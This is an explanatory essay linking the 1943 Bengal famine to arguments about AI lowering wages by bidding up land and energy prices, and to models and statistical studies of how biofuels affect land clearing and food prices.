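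The victims were mostly the people Sen's theory would predict. In a survey of 386 villages, 1.3% of families who farmed their own land or sharecropped became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers' families and 9.6% of fishing families. In five villages in the Faridpur district, the famine wiped out 40% of labourers' families but 6% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. Prices were only one cause. The authorities had removed boats that could carry more than ten people, in case invading Japanese troops used them, and many fishermen lost their livelihoods.

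Sen thought that speculation and panic made the 1943 famine much worse, as farmers and traders held back rice because they hoped for higher prices or feared going without. Critics have disputed both this claim and his estimate of supply.

In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) argues that there was a real shortage and that the authorities knew it. He points out that Bengal had little food to spare even in normal times, when a crop of 9 million tons provided fewer than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man. In late 1942 a cyclone and a fungal disease damaged the main rice crop, and Japan's conquest of Burma had already cut off Burmese imports. In February 1943 Bengal's agriculture minister put the crop at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. A leading merchant thought the gap was only about a million tons after counting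 leftover stocks and the next harvest.

Searches in 1943 found little evidence that hoarding had turned a small shortfall into the Bengal famine. In June, officials searched the countryside and found a little over 300,000 tons, almost none of which the Bengal government considered surplus. In August, 2,850 officers visited about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. Calcutta had about a month's supply. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. Ó Gráda adds that prices would have fallen further after the next harvest if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks.

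*Professor Sen's explanations examined* disputes the idea that higher incomes drove up demand. If a tenth of the population had raised their daily grain consumption from 14 ounces to 17, total demand would have grown by only 1.8%. If supply could not respond before the next harvest and the elasticity of demand was 0.1, the rule of thumb gives a price rise of 18%, far below the near-quadrupling in the table. The calculation covers only what people ate, so it leaves out stockpiling and general inflation.

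Ó Gráda concludes that nobody can now determine the size of the shortage accurately. But the pattern of deaths gives Sen's approach some support. Across 24 districts, the fall in farm output did not explain where deaths rose most. Many of the worst-hit districts were in the east, where the harvest had fallen less but people normally depended on rice from elsewhere. Rice on the black market there eventually cost about twice as much as in Calcutta, and traders were not moving enough of it to close the price gap.

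Outbidding by richer buyers therefore only partly explains the famine. The food supply had probably shrunk by more than Sen believed. Richer buyers took part of what was left, and prices helped determine who went without. Ó Gráda puts most of the blame on the British government's wartime priorities. In July 1943, when officials asked for ships to carry grain, the war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Ceylon for further instructions.

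### When machines multiply and land does not

Bengal's labourers could no longer afford enough food because its price rose far faster than their wages. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued that AI could eventually put most workers in a similar position.

The argument assumes that AI systems and robots can do any job as well as a person. Firms build more of them whenever a machine brings in more than it costs, so the total number of workers, human and mechanical, can grow quickly. The amount of land is fixed, and energy supplies may not keep up. As more workers share each acre and each unit of power, an extra worker adds less to output. Employers will not pay a worker more than that worker adds, so wages fall. They can fall as low as the cost of building and running a machine, which may be less than a person needs for food and housing.

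A standard textbook formula gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that

**output = A × L^0.7 × F^0.3**

where L is all labour, human and machine, F is a fixed supply of land and energy, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is 70% of output divided by L. If machines multiply L by 1,000 and nothing else changes, output grows 126-fold but the wage falls to 13% of what it was. The rent on land and energy rises 126-fold. A day's pay then rents a thousandth as much land as before.

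If technology also improves eightfold, the wage again buys as many goods in general as it did originally. But rents rise another eightfold, so a day's pay still rents only a thousandth as much land as it did originally. Workers could afford plenty of things that need little land or energy and still struggle to pay for a home. The exponents are only illustrative, but the effect is in the same direction whenever the supply of labour multiplies while the supply of something essential does not.

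Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal judgements, not model results, and the outcome depends heavily on how fully machines can replace people.

### Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less to do it than anyone else would. A brilliant investor who is also a very fast typist still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from deals.

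In Smith's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for medicine gives up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. Making AI cheaper does not remove the human's comparative advantage. As long as computing power is limited, people have to choose where to use it, and its best uses are worth more in a richer world.

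The argument depends on a bottleneck that limits machines but not people, such as computing power, which human brains do not need. Energy and land do not meet this condition, because people and data centres both use them. Smith accepts that if owners can turn more energy into more AI with few other constraints, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food.

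This can happen while the human doctor keeps her comparative advantage. Suppose her $200 has to cover a day's living costs, and demand from data centres raises the price of the land and power used to provide her food and housing until those costs reach $250. The hospital still has no better use for her time, but cannot pay her enough to live on. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI needs fewer physical resources than a person to do the same work, it would be more profitable to produce more AI with the resources that keep the person alive.

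Horses are the usual cautionary example of competition with machines. Their numbers collapsed once people had motor vehicles, even though they never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Smith notes that feed was not the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

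Smith doubts that energy alone will limit AI. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that much of the difficulty of making computing power comes from something other than energy. If that remains true, the bottleneck in computing power protects human workers. Smith and Barnett therefore disagree less about economic theory than about which resource will run short first. In a new preface to the essay, republished in 2026, Smith described the economic danger as AI taking so much land and energy that too little remained for people, and called for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not a hard cap.

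### What could keep people fed

Wages are not people's only income. In the formula above, the owners of land and energy become enormously richer while pay collapses, so anyone with a large enough share of those assets can live well without working. Governments can also tax the owners and pay everyone else. But the gains do not automatically reach people without assets, and someone who sells land to get through a bad year loses the income it would later have brought in. During the Bengal famine, 22.9% of families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land.

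Machines may also be imperfect substitutes for people. Smith discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can grow without limit if a few tasks remain that only humans can do. Everything else becomes abundant, so human work, which is still scarce, becomes more valuable. If machines take over the last of those tasks, wages fall suddenly and steeply, though not to zero. Rising wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that workers are safe.

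*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes another model, in which AI displaces routine workers and people move to tasks at the frontier of knowledge. Garicano finds the evidence mixed so far, although payroll data show early-career employment falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. Moving to new tasks helps workers only if those tasks pay enough. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular wage or number of jobs.

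Cheaper food would lower the wage people need to survive. If AI helped farmers grow several times as much on each acre, or made food with very little land, a small income might be enough. This reply is plausible, and automation has made people much richer in the past. But technology would have to reduce the land and energy needed for food faster than machines drove up the price of both, and people also need land to live on.

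Governments could limit how much land and power machines may use. Smith thinks most would do so before letting their citizens starve, and horses never had a government that answered to them. Some evidence supports this optimism. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies with a free press, because hungry voters can punish politicians. Ó Gráda cites research by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states with higher newspaper circulation and more accountable governments gave more generous disaster relief. Bengal in 1943 had some elected politicians and newspapers, but it was under British rule and wartime censorship.

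### Losing the power to set limits

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could also weaken this protection. Governments look after their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because the state needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and companies' AI profits provide most of the tax revenue, the state has less reason to listen to people who contribute neither. AI companies would also have more money to influence laws and public opinion, so companies that outbid households for land could also help defeat laws meant to protect those households.

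Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In what they call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Markets might also stop supplying some goods that only humans need, as humans account for a shrinking share of spending. Either outcome could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover, if firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore do not think it is enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend.

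The argument is about a possible future, and its weakest part is the claim that governments would stop protecting people they no longer need. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but democracies pay them pensions, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections have never been tested in a state that could do without nearly all of its citizens' labour. No such state has existed, so there is no direct evidence either way.

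Bengal fits their account in one respect, in that the government first protected the workers needed for the war effort from the price of rice. Schemes to feed Calcutta's industrial workforce began in August 1942. The city did not adopt an official policy of relief for destitute people from the countryside until a year later, when thousands were already starving in its streets.

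## Computer models of land cleared because of biofuels

When ethanol makes corn more expensive, poor households eat less and farmers try to grow more. Some of those farmers, often in countries that use no American ethanol, plough up grassland or cut down forest. Economists call this indirect land-use change (ILUC), the conversion of land elsewhere because a new use of crops raised prices. A Brazilian farmer who clears a field for soybeans sees a better price but cannot tell how much of it is due to American fuel law. Since nobody can identify the fields cleared because of ethanol, researchers estimate their area with equilibrium models. These are computer models that calculate the prices at which supply equals demand, either in one sector such as farming (partial equilibrium) or in the whole economy (general equilibrium).

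### The estimate that started the dispute

Until 2008, most studies found that corn ethanol caused modestly lower greenhouse gas emissions than gasoline. Burning ethanol releases carbon dioxide, but the studies gave it credit for the carbon the corn took out of the air as it grew. In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) argued that this counted the carbon benefit of using land for fuel but left out the carbon lost by diverting the land from other uses. If distillers take corn that people or animals would have eaten, farmers have to replace most of it somewhere else.

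"Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land ..." (2008) used a partial equilibrium model of world agriculture to compare two versions of 2016, one with 56 billion litres (15 billion gallons) more American corn ethanol than the other. In the version with more ethanol, corn cost 40% more, soybeans 20% more and wheat 17% more, and American corn exports were 62% lower. The extra ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. In response, farmers in the model brought 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation around the world, an area slightly larger than Kentucky. Of this, 2.8 million hectares were in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the United States.

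Clearing land releases the carbon in its plants and some of the carbon in its soil. Searchinger and colleagues estimated average emissions of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare, which includes other greenhouse gases according to how much warming they cause. In their model, replacing gasoline with corn ethanol would have cut emissions by 20% without land clearing, but nearly doubled them over 30 years once clearing was included. The fuel would have needed 167 years to make up for the carbon released by the clearing.

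Clearing 10.8 million hectares releases 351 tonnes per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in total. A hectare of corn used for ethanol saves 1.8 tonnes a year compared with gasoline, so 12.8 million hectares save about 23 million tonnes a year. At that rate, offsetting the release takes about 165 years, which matches the published payback time apart from rounding.

Searchinger and colleagues also tried assumptions that favoured ethanol. Higher yields supplied a fifth of the replacement grain, each cleared hectare released half as much carbon, and ethanol's emissions saving before counting land clearing doubled to 40%. The payback time fell from 167 years to 34. The effects multiply (167 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 is about 33), so a few moderate changes can cut the payback time by four-fifths.

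### The first critics

Michael Wang of Argonne National Laboratory had developed GREET, a model that adds up emissions from each stage of making and using a fuel. Searchinger's team had used it for all emissions except those from land clearing. Wang and Haq (2008), in *Letter to Science*, objected first to the size of the ethanol increase. Searchinger's study compared 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol with 30 billion, but Congress had just capped corn ethanol's part of the mandate at 15 billion. The size of the increase greatly affects the total area of land cleared but has little effect on the damage per gallon. When Searchinger and colleagues modelled an increase of 30.6 billion litres instead of 56 billion, land-clearing emissions per unit of fuel were only 10% lower.

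Wang and Haq also thought the study undervalued distillers grains as animal feed. It had assumed that a pound of this feed replaces a pound of corn, although distillers grains are 28% protein and corn is 9%. They put the true value at least 23% higher. This is a real but small correction, because the feed would then replace about 41% of the diverted corn instead of a third, and farmers would have about 12% less grain to make up.

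Their objection about the type of land was more serious. The study assumed that farmers would convert forest and grassland in the same proportions as in the 1990s, but Brazil had since slowed deforestation, and China was turning poor cropland back into grass and forest. Wang and Haq also pointed out that American corn exports had stayed near 2 billion bushels a year, and had reached 2.45 billion in 2007 as ethanol production boomed. They saw no sign that ethanol had yet caused farmers abroad to clear land. But steady exports are weak evidence, because exports might have been higher without the ethanol boom.

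They argued that a better estimate would need a general equilibrium model, and one soon appeared. Liska and Perrin (2009) reported in *Indirect land use emissions in the life cycle of biofuels* that researchers using GTAP, a general equilibrium model developed at Purdue University, found that 57 billion litres of extra corn ethanol would add 10.5 million hectares of cropland, almost the same as the 2008 figure.

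Liska and Perrin thought the logic of indirect land-use change was clear but its size was very uncertain, because each step from fuel demand to land clearing depends on responses that researchers know only roughly. They also listed effects that the 2008 study had left out of its total. The largest reduction in emissions came from livestock, because expensive feed means fewer animals. They estimated this reduction at 58 million tonnes a year, compared with 127 million tonnes of emissions from land clearing.

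If that is right, nearly half of the climate damage disappears. But there are fewer animals because people eat less meat and dairy. In the 2008 model, world consumption of meat fell by 0.9% and of dairy by 0.6%. This counts in ethanol's favour in a carbon account, although about half of the effect reflected poorer diets in developing countries.

### From fuel demand to carbon

The models differ in detail, but most follow the same steps. A fuel requirement creates demand for a crop, and the modeller subtracts whatever comes back as feed. The price of crops then rises until the gap closes, partly because people and animals consume less, partly because farmers harvest more from existing fields, and partly because they plant new ones. The modeller decides what was growing on the new fields before and how much carbon it held. The last step is a division:

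**land-use emissions per unit of fuel = (new cropland × carbon released per hectare) ÷ (fuel made per year × number of years)**

The 2008 study estimated that, after accounting for the returned feed, farmers would clear 10.8 million hectares to replace grain from about 8.5 million hectares. The new area would be larger, even though people would eat slightly less, because farmers in other countries generally harvest less per hectare than American farmers do.

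Feed is a co-product, something useful that comes out of the same process as the fuel. A modeller can subtract the crops that the co-product replaces, as Searchinger's team did, or divide the emissions among the products. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), the draft analysis for the 2026 and 2027 fuel volumes, divides some emissions by energy content. At an average plant, ethanol contains 63% of the energy in the products, distillers grains 33% and corn oil 4%. EPA therefore assigns 4% of the emissions from growing the corn to diesel made from the corn oil, but it assigns all the indirect land-use change to the ethanol. This is an accounting choice, since both fuels come from the same kernels.

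The type of land cleared can matter more than its area. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that clearing a hectare of forest releases 604 to 1,146 tonnes of greenhouse gases, while clearing a hectare of grassland or savannah releases 75 to 305. They calculated that Brazilian sugarcane ethanol would take four years to offset the emissions from land conversion if the cane replaced only tropical grazing land. If the displaced ranchers then cleared rainforest for their cattle, it could take 45 years.

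Clearing land releases most of the carbon soon afterwards, but the land can go on supporting fuel production for decades. To calculate emissions per unit of fuel, modellers spread the initial release over a number of years, which they call amortisation. Over 30 years, the land clearing in the 2008 study comes to 104 grams for each megajoule of ethanol (about three tablespoons). The same clearing would come to 156 grams over 20 years, or 31 grams over 100 years.

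EPA also uses 30 years. Its reasons are that a typical biofuel plant lasts about that long, longer forecasts are more uncertain, and cutting emissions soon has particular benefits. Some commenters on its original method wanted 100 years. No measurement could settle this, because the choice depends partly on how much people care about warming now versus later.

### Why later estimates are lower

In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) collected three later estimates for corn ethanol and added their own higher estimate, based on observed land conversion. The table also includes the 2008 figures.

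| Estimate | Land-use change (grams per megajoule) | All emissions from ethanol (grams per megajoule) | Difference from gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | 177 | +93% |
| EPA's 2010 analysis, for 2022 | 26.3 | 73.2 | −21% |
| California, for 2019 | 19.8 | 71.0 | −24% |
| GREET, for 2020 | 7.4 | 53.6 | −42% |

The highest land-use figure is 14 times the lowest. EPA's 26.3 grams is 30.1 grams from clearing abroad minus 3.8 grams saved in the United States, so the agency expected all the net emissions to come from overseas.

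GREET contains no model of crop markets, so its users take land-use changes from an economic model. Both its figure and California's rely on versions of GTAP, whose estimate of the area of new cropland had been very close to Searchinger's. The gap between 20 and 7 therefore comes from different inputs and carbon data within one family of models. A petition to EPA, *Request for Correction of Information* (2016), cited GREET for a range of 4 to 10 grams. It attributed the fall in estimates since EPA's 2010 analysis to better land databases, new elasticities and better figures for the carbon in soils and plants.

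One of those elasticities is the response of yields to price. Farmers who expect a better price may buy more fertiliser or improve their drainage, which raises yields on existing fields and reduces the need for new land. Higher prices can also lower yields, because farmers may plant poorer land or grow corn every year instead of rotating crops. The 2008 study assumed that these effects cancelled out, leaving only the usual growth in yields over time.

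California's regulator later tested values of 0.05 and 0.10 for this elasticity. The Renewable Fuels Association, which represents ethanol producers, complained that the central value from Purdue's modellers was 0.25.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a 1% price rise makes farmers plant 0.15% more land and makes people and animals consume 0.10% less. The share of the missing grain that comes from new land is then 0.15 divided by the sum of all three responses:

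| Yield increase when the price rises 1% | Share from new land | Share from new land if consumption cannot fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25% | 30% | 38% |

Raising the assumed response of crop yields to prices from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the new cropland by 40%. The Renewable Fuels Association said that the low values relied on very short-term data, which is a reasonable objection because farmers need several seasons to change how they farm. But a slow response is also harder to measure. American corn yields rose by 1.6% a year between 1980 and 2006, according to Wang and Haq, and it is hard to tell how much of this rise was due to prices and how much to better seeds that farmers would have bought anyway.

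The last column shows the results if a modeller gives ethanol no credit for people eating less. EPA's *Estimating biofuel climate effects* (2022), a presentation by the researcher Richard Plevin, describes a fuller test of this choice. The test ran GTAP many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, both with food consumption free to fall and with it fixed. The result for each fuel is a spread of possible values, which shows the uncertainty better than a single number given to a decimal place.

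Emissions estimates also depend on how a model treats pasture. When crops take over grazing land, ranchers can clear forest to replace it or keep more cattle on each remaining hectare. The easier a model makes the second option, the lower its estimate of emissions. Growth Energy's *Review of GHG Emissions of Corn Ethanol under the EPA RFS2*, from another ethanol trade group, argued that EPA's 2010 modelling made this option too hard and that GTAP represented it more accurately. The Renewable Fuels Association wanted California to raise one setting for the yield of Brazilian cropland and pasture from 0.4 to 0.6, which by itself lowered corn ethanol's estimated land-use emissions from 19.6 to 17.8 grams.

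Ranchers can keep more cattle per hectare, so a model that ruled this out would overestimate the damage. But a model can also underestimate it by making it too easy to fit cattle onto less land whenever crops need the space. The industry groups have a financial interest in low estimates, and those estimates have also drawn criticism. In 2017, USDA released a consultancy's review of the evidence on corn ethanol. Malins and Searle (2019), in *A critique of lifecycle emissions modeling*, disputed how the review reached its favourable estimates.

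### Running the models side by side

By 2022, EPA's original method was badly out of date. It combined an American farm model with a separate one for the rest of the world, and some of the software no longer worked. After a workshop that year, the agency decided to run the same three scenarios through five models, as EPA's *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling* describes. The scenarios were a reference case, an increase in corn ethanol and an increase in soybean biodiesel. The models were GREET, GTAP-BIO (a version of GTAP), ADAGE, GCAM and GLOBIOM.

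EPA published the results in June 2023. The models' estimates of land-use change varied significantly, even with the same scenarios. EPA did not try to decide which economic model was closest to the truth, because that would have required "extensive validation tools that are not currently available". In most of the models, doubling the amount of fuel roughly doubled the effects, which supports Searchinger's earlier claim that emissions per gallon depend little on the size of the increase.

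For the 2026 and 2027 fuel volumes, EPA chose GCAM and GLOBIOM, both partial equilibrium models that calculate changes over time. It did not use GTAP-BIO, which covers only a single year, or ADAGE, which needed updates that the agency could not finish in time. EPA also modelled all the crop-based fuels together. If a modeller increases only corn ethanol, farmers can switch from soybeans to corn, and if only soybean diesel increases, they can switch from corn to soybeans. A law that requires more of both leaves less room for switching, so adding up separate results for each fuel can understate the land needed.

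The draft analysis compares a world with higher fuel volumes from 2026 to 2028, held steady until 2055, with a world that has no Renewable Fuel Standard. Corn ethanol makes up only about 6% of the extra energy from crops, and most of the rest is diesel from soybean and canola oil. The results therefore cannot replace the corn ethanol figures above, but they show how far apart two current models can be. Adding up the yearly figures for crop-based fuels in EPA's lower-volume scenario gives these totals, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

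| Source of emissions, 2026–2055 | GCAM | GLOBIOM |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use change | 287 | 451 |
| Growing crops and raising livestock | 123 | 163 |
| Fossil fuel use | −272 | −808 |
| Total | 139 | −193 |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Crop-based fuels increase emissions in one of two models, GCAM and GLOBIOM, and reduce them in the other. First-year emissions from land clearing are 287 million tonnes in GCAM and 168 million in GLOBIOM, but GLOBIOM has the higher total over 30 years. In GLOBIOM, American farmers mostly switch between crops at first, partly because its default settings exclude clearing natural land in the United States. As soybean oil goes into fuel, food and industrial users elsewhere switch to palm oil. Some of that palm oil comes from plantations on drained peat in Southeast Asia, which keeps releasing carbon for decades.

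The totals have opposite signs because the two analyses treat oil use differently. GLOBIOM does not cover energy markets, so EPA assumed that each unit of biofuel replaces a unit of fossil fuel. In GCAM, much of the extra American biofuel comes from countries that then use less biofuel and burn more oil instead. Lower American demand also makes oil slightly cheaper, so people abroad use more of it. For every 100 units of energy in the extra American biofuel, American oil use falls by 105 units and oil use elsewhere rises by 67, so world oil use falls by 38.

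EPA called both results plausible and favoured neither. It also credited fuels from used cooking oil, animal fat, landfill gas and similar sources with saving about 480 million tonnes, assuming that using these materials for fuel has no significant effect on markets. With that saving included, the whole programme reduces emissions in both models. These figures come from the June 2025 draft, which the agency planned to revise for the final rule.

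### Why another model would not settle it

An estimate of indirect land-use change depends on what would have happened without biofuels, so no later observation can directly confirm or refute it. Modelers therefore lack the feedback that improves ordinary forecasts. The effect is also small compared with everything else that changes land use. In the 2008 study, ethanol added about 1.1 million hectares of cropland a year. Liska and Perrin compared this with recent world cropland growth of 4.3 million hectares a year and forest loss of 7.2 million hectares a year.

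Actual clearing does not follow prices reliably either. In the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, the correlation between the soybean price and deforestation for soybeans was 0.72 between 2001 and 2004. Over the next four years, the correlation between the price and Amazon deforestation was −0.53, because deforestation fell even when prices rose. Liska and Perrin noted that deforestation might have fallen faster without biofuels, so the later figures are not necessarily evidence against the models.

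Agreement between models is weak evidence when they share assumptions. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, reviewed the field in 2022 and did not settle on a best model. They warned, in a report that EPA quotes, that it is often impossible to find methods that do not share many assumptions. Two early estimates were close, at 10.8 and 10.5 million hectares, but later versions of GTAP produced much lower emissions.

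Part of the disagreement is about responsibility rather than facts. In its draft, EPA asked the public whether it should count emissions outside the United States and take account of foreign governments' policies. Suppose high soybean prices lead a farmer to clear forest that the local government had promised to protect. The clearing might not have happened if there had been no ethanol law, or if the government had kept its promise. Researchers can use a model to estimate what would change in either case, but not to decide how much blame belongs to the law and how much to the government.

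A simulation can change the amount of ethanol and hold everything else constant, which no field study can do. Simulations are therefore good at showing what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions matter most. The yield calculation above, for instance, suggests that better measurements of how farmers respond to prices would be more useful than a sixth model. A simulation cannot show that its assumptions are true, or that ethanol caused the loss of any particular forest.

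A biofuel can also harm people even when the estimate of land clearing is low. In GLOBIOM's simulations, when soybean oil goes into fuel, people replace the lost calories with palm oil, meat and dairy, so little hunger can appear in the results. Searchinger and colleagues warned that if governments protected forests to limit clearing, less new land would be available, crop prices would rise further and people would eat less. Estimated land-use emissions would fall, but poor households would be worse off.

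## Statistical studies of biofuels and food prices

The accuracy of an equilibrium model depends on the elasticities its builders put into it. Other economists have instead used decades of recorded harvests, stocks and prices to estimate how much biofuels raised food prices. Many of them wanted to explain the price spike of 2007 and 2008. Between January 2005 and June 2008, the world price of corn almost tripled, the price of wheat rose by 127% and that of rice by 170%, and people rioted over food in several countries. American ethanol and European biodiesel production was growing fast at the time, but oil was also getting more expensive, Australia was in drought, and governments were banning grain exports.

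### Dividing up the 2008 price spike

World Bank economist Donald Mitchell produced the best-known estimate in *A Note on Rising Food Prices* (2008). He started from a 130% rise in an index of traded food prices between January 2002 and June 2008 and subtracted the causes he could measure. Higher energy prices added 15 to 20 percentage points by making fertiliser, farm fuel and freight more expensive. The weaker dollar added about 20 more, because foreign sellers want more dollars for their grain when each dollar is worth less. Mitchell attributed most of the remaining 70 to 75% of the increase to biofuels and to the low grain stocks, changes in land use, speculation and export bans that he thought they had caused.

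The estimate was controversial before he published it. A draft leaked to the press in early July 2008, and Reuters predicted tension with the White House, which supported biofuels (quoted in Center for Global Development, *Another Volley in the Battle over Biofuels*, 2008). Within days the consultant John Urbanchuk wrote a rebuttal, *Critique of World Bank Working Paper* (2008), which the ethanol industry's trade association put on its website. Urbanchuk pointed out that the Bank had meant the draft only for internal use.

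Mitchell counted the knock-on effects because biofuels may have made rice more expensive even though distillers weren't buying any. Between 2001 and 2007, the eight largest wheat exporters planted 8.4 million more hectares of rapeseed and sunflower, which European refiners turn into diesel. He calculated that if farmers had grown wheat on that land instead, wheat stocks in 2007 would have been almost as large as in 2001. In fact, they had fallen by almost half. Wheat prices rose sharply in 2007, which alarmed governments, and India banned rice exports that October. From January to April 2008 the price of rice almost tripled, although production and stocks had hardly changed.

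The wheat calculation favors his argument by assuming that every extra tonne would have been stored. More wheat would have lowered the price, so people and animals would have eaten more of it and farmers would have planted less.

Baffes and Haniotis (2010), in *Placing the 2006/08 Commodity Price Boom into Perspective*, gave biofuels a smaller role. They noted that biofuels took up only about 1.5% of the world's grain and oilseed land, and that corn prices barely moved when American ethanol first expanded, then spiked when its growth was slowing. They put more weight on energy prices, and thought that investment funds buying commodities might be partly responsible for the spike. The table lists the main rival causes, with evidence from Mitchell and from Baffes and Haniotis.

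| Cause | Reason to think it mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Crude reached $133 a barrel in July 2008, up 94% in a year | Farm and freight costs rose far less than food prices |
| Drought and poor harvests | Australia, the EU and Ukraine exported roughly 19 million tonnes less grain | Other exporters sold about 22 million tonnes more |
| Export bans | Rice prices climbed steadily after India's ban | Governments were mostly reacting to prices that had already risen |
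| The dollar | It fell 26% against the currencies of American farm customers | Many countries' policies keep exchange rates from fully affecting local prices |
| Low stocks | Stocks of several crops, relative to use, were the lowest since the early 1970s | Other causes on this list had run them down |
| Speculation | Index funds held an estimated $250–300 billion of commodities | Buyers betting on higher prices should have made grain pile up, and it didn't |
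| Richer diets in Asia | Incomes in China and India were growing fast | Their grain use grew more slowly than in the late 1990s |

Subtracting the known causes from the total cannot show how much biofuels contributed. Anything the researcher forgets or underestimates ends up in the remainder. The remainder also depends on how the causes combine. Mitchell added them up, but the effects of a weaker dollar and more expensive fertiliser might well multiply. If each raises prices by 20%, together they raise them by 44%, and the other causes account for a further rise of 60% (2.3 ÷ 1.44 is about 1.6) instead of the 90 percentage points left by subtraction.

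Causes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a drought alone would have raised prices by only 5% and ethanol alone by only 10%, because merchants could have met either shortage from storage. Together, they use up the stored grain and raise prices by 40%. Ethanol added 35 percentage points if we count the drought first, but only 10 if we count ethanol first. Neither answer is wrong, and better price data would not settle which to use.

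Mitchell himself called his method "ad hoc". Its advantage was that he could include things like panicking governments, which formal models usually omit.

A close statistical fit doesn't solve the problem either. *The Food Crises* (2011) combines speculators and ethanol in one model of food prices. With the 2007–08 peak left out, simple accelerating curves fit both the food price index and the growth of corn ethanol almost perfectly. But many other things, including Chinese incomes, also accelerated between 1999 and 2010 and would fit about as well.

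### Using the weather to measure elasticities

A better approach is to measure how supply and demand respond to prices, then calculate how the extra demand for ethanol should have affected prices. This is difficult because prices and quantities affect each other. In 2004, for example, a fungus called soybean rust reached the United States, and some farmers planted corn instead of soybeans to avoid the cost of fungicide. Traders expected a smaller soybean crop, so the price of soybean futures (contracts for later delivery) rose. Someone comparing only prices and planting would have seen farmers growing fewer soybeans at a higher price, and might have concluded that farmers do not respond to prices.

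*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) used the weather to get around this. A hot summer in Iowa shrinks the harvest but has almost no effect on how much food people want. If the price then rises and people buy less, they must be responding to the price.

They added up the calories in corn, wheat, rice and soybeans, which provide about three-quarters of the calories in the world's food production. For each crop in each major producing country, they fitted a trend to the yields since 1961 and treated each year's departure from it as luck, mostly due to weather. They estimated the elasticity of demand from how consumption changed when bad luck raised that year's price. They estimated the elasticity of supply using bad luck in earlier years. After a poor harvest, merchants draw down their stocks, so the expected price of the next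 crop rises before farmers plant it. They measured how much more food farmers then produced.

In the working-paper version, Roberts and Schlenker (2010) estimated a supply elasticity of 0.08 to 0.13 and a demand elasticity of 0.05 to 0.08. Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, allowed for hidden influences that last from one year to the next and estimated 0.11 for supply and 0.05 for demand. These are even lower than the 0.2 and 0.1 in the first example of a scarce staple.

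In 2009 the Renewable Fuel Standard required about 11 billion gallons of biofuel. Making that much ethanol takes about a third of the American corn crop, or 5% of the world's calories from the four staples. The rule of thumb gives a price rise of 31% (5 ÷ 0.16), close to the 30% in the working paper. If a third of the calories return as animal feed, the rise is 20%. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 14% to 35%. It extends further above the estimate than below because the calculation divides by the elasticities, so slightly smaller elasticities can give a much higher price.

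The estimates depend heavily on whether weather data is included. When Roberts and Schlenker used only price and quantity data, the elasticities of supply and demand were both below 0.02, and the predicted price rise was almost 200%.

Low elasticities also weaken the argument that biofuels have little effect on food prices because they use only 1.5% of the land. Using even 1.5% of the calories would raise prices by about 9%. American corn produces many calories per acre, so its share of the world's food is larger than its share of the land.

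A 30% price rise would cost food buyers about $155 billion a year. Farmers would gain most of that, so much of the effect is a transfer from countries that import food to countries that export it. But a 20 or 30% rise is far too small to explain the whole spike, in which the price of corn nearly quadrupled. Roberts and Schlenker concluded that other causes probably mattered more.

Their results also provide a check on the models of land clearing. Nearly all the extra supply came from planting more land rather than from higher yields, and they predicted that the mandate would add about 30 million acres of the four crops. After adjusting for the returned feed and scaling up to the 15 billion gallons in Searchinger's 2008 model, that is about 11 million hectares, close to the model's 10.8 million. The match is partly luck, and some of the land would have come from other crops or pasture rather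 than forest. Still, half a century of harvest data makes the 2008 estimate of new cropland look less extreme.

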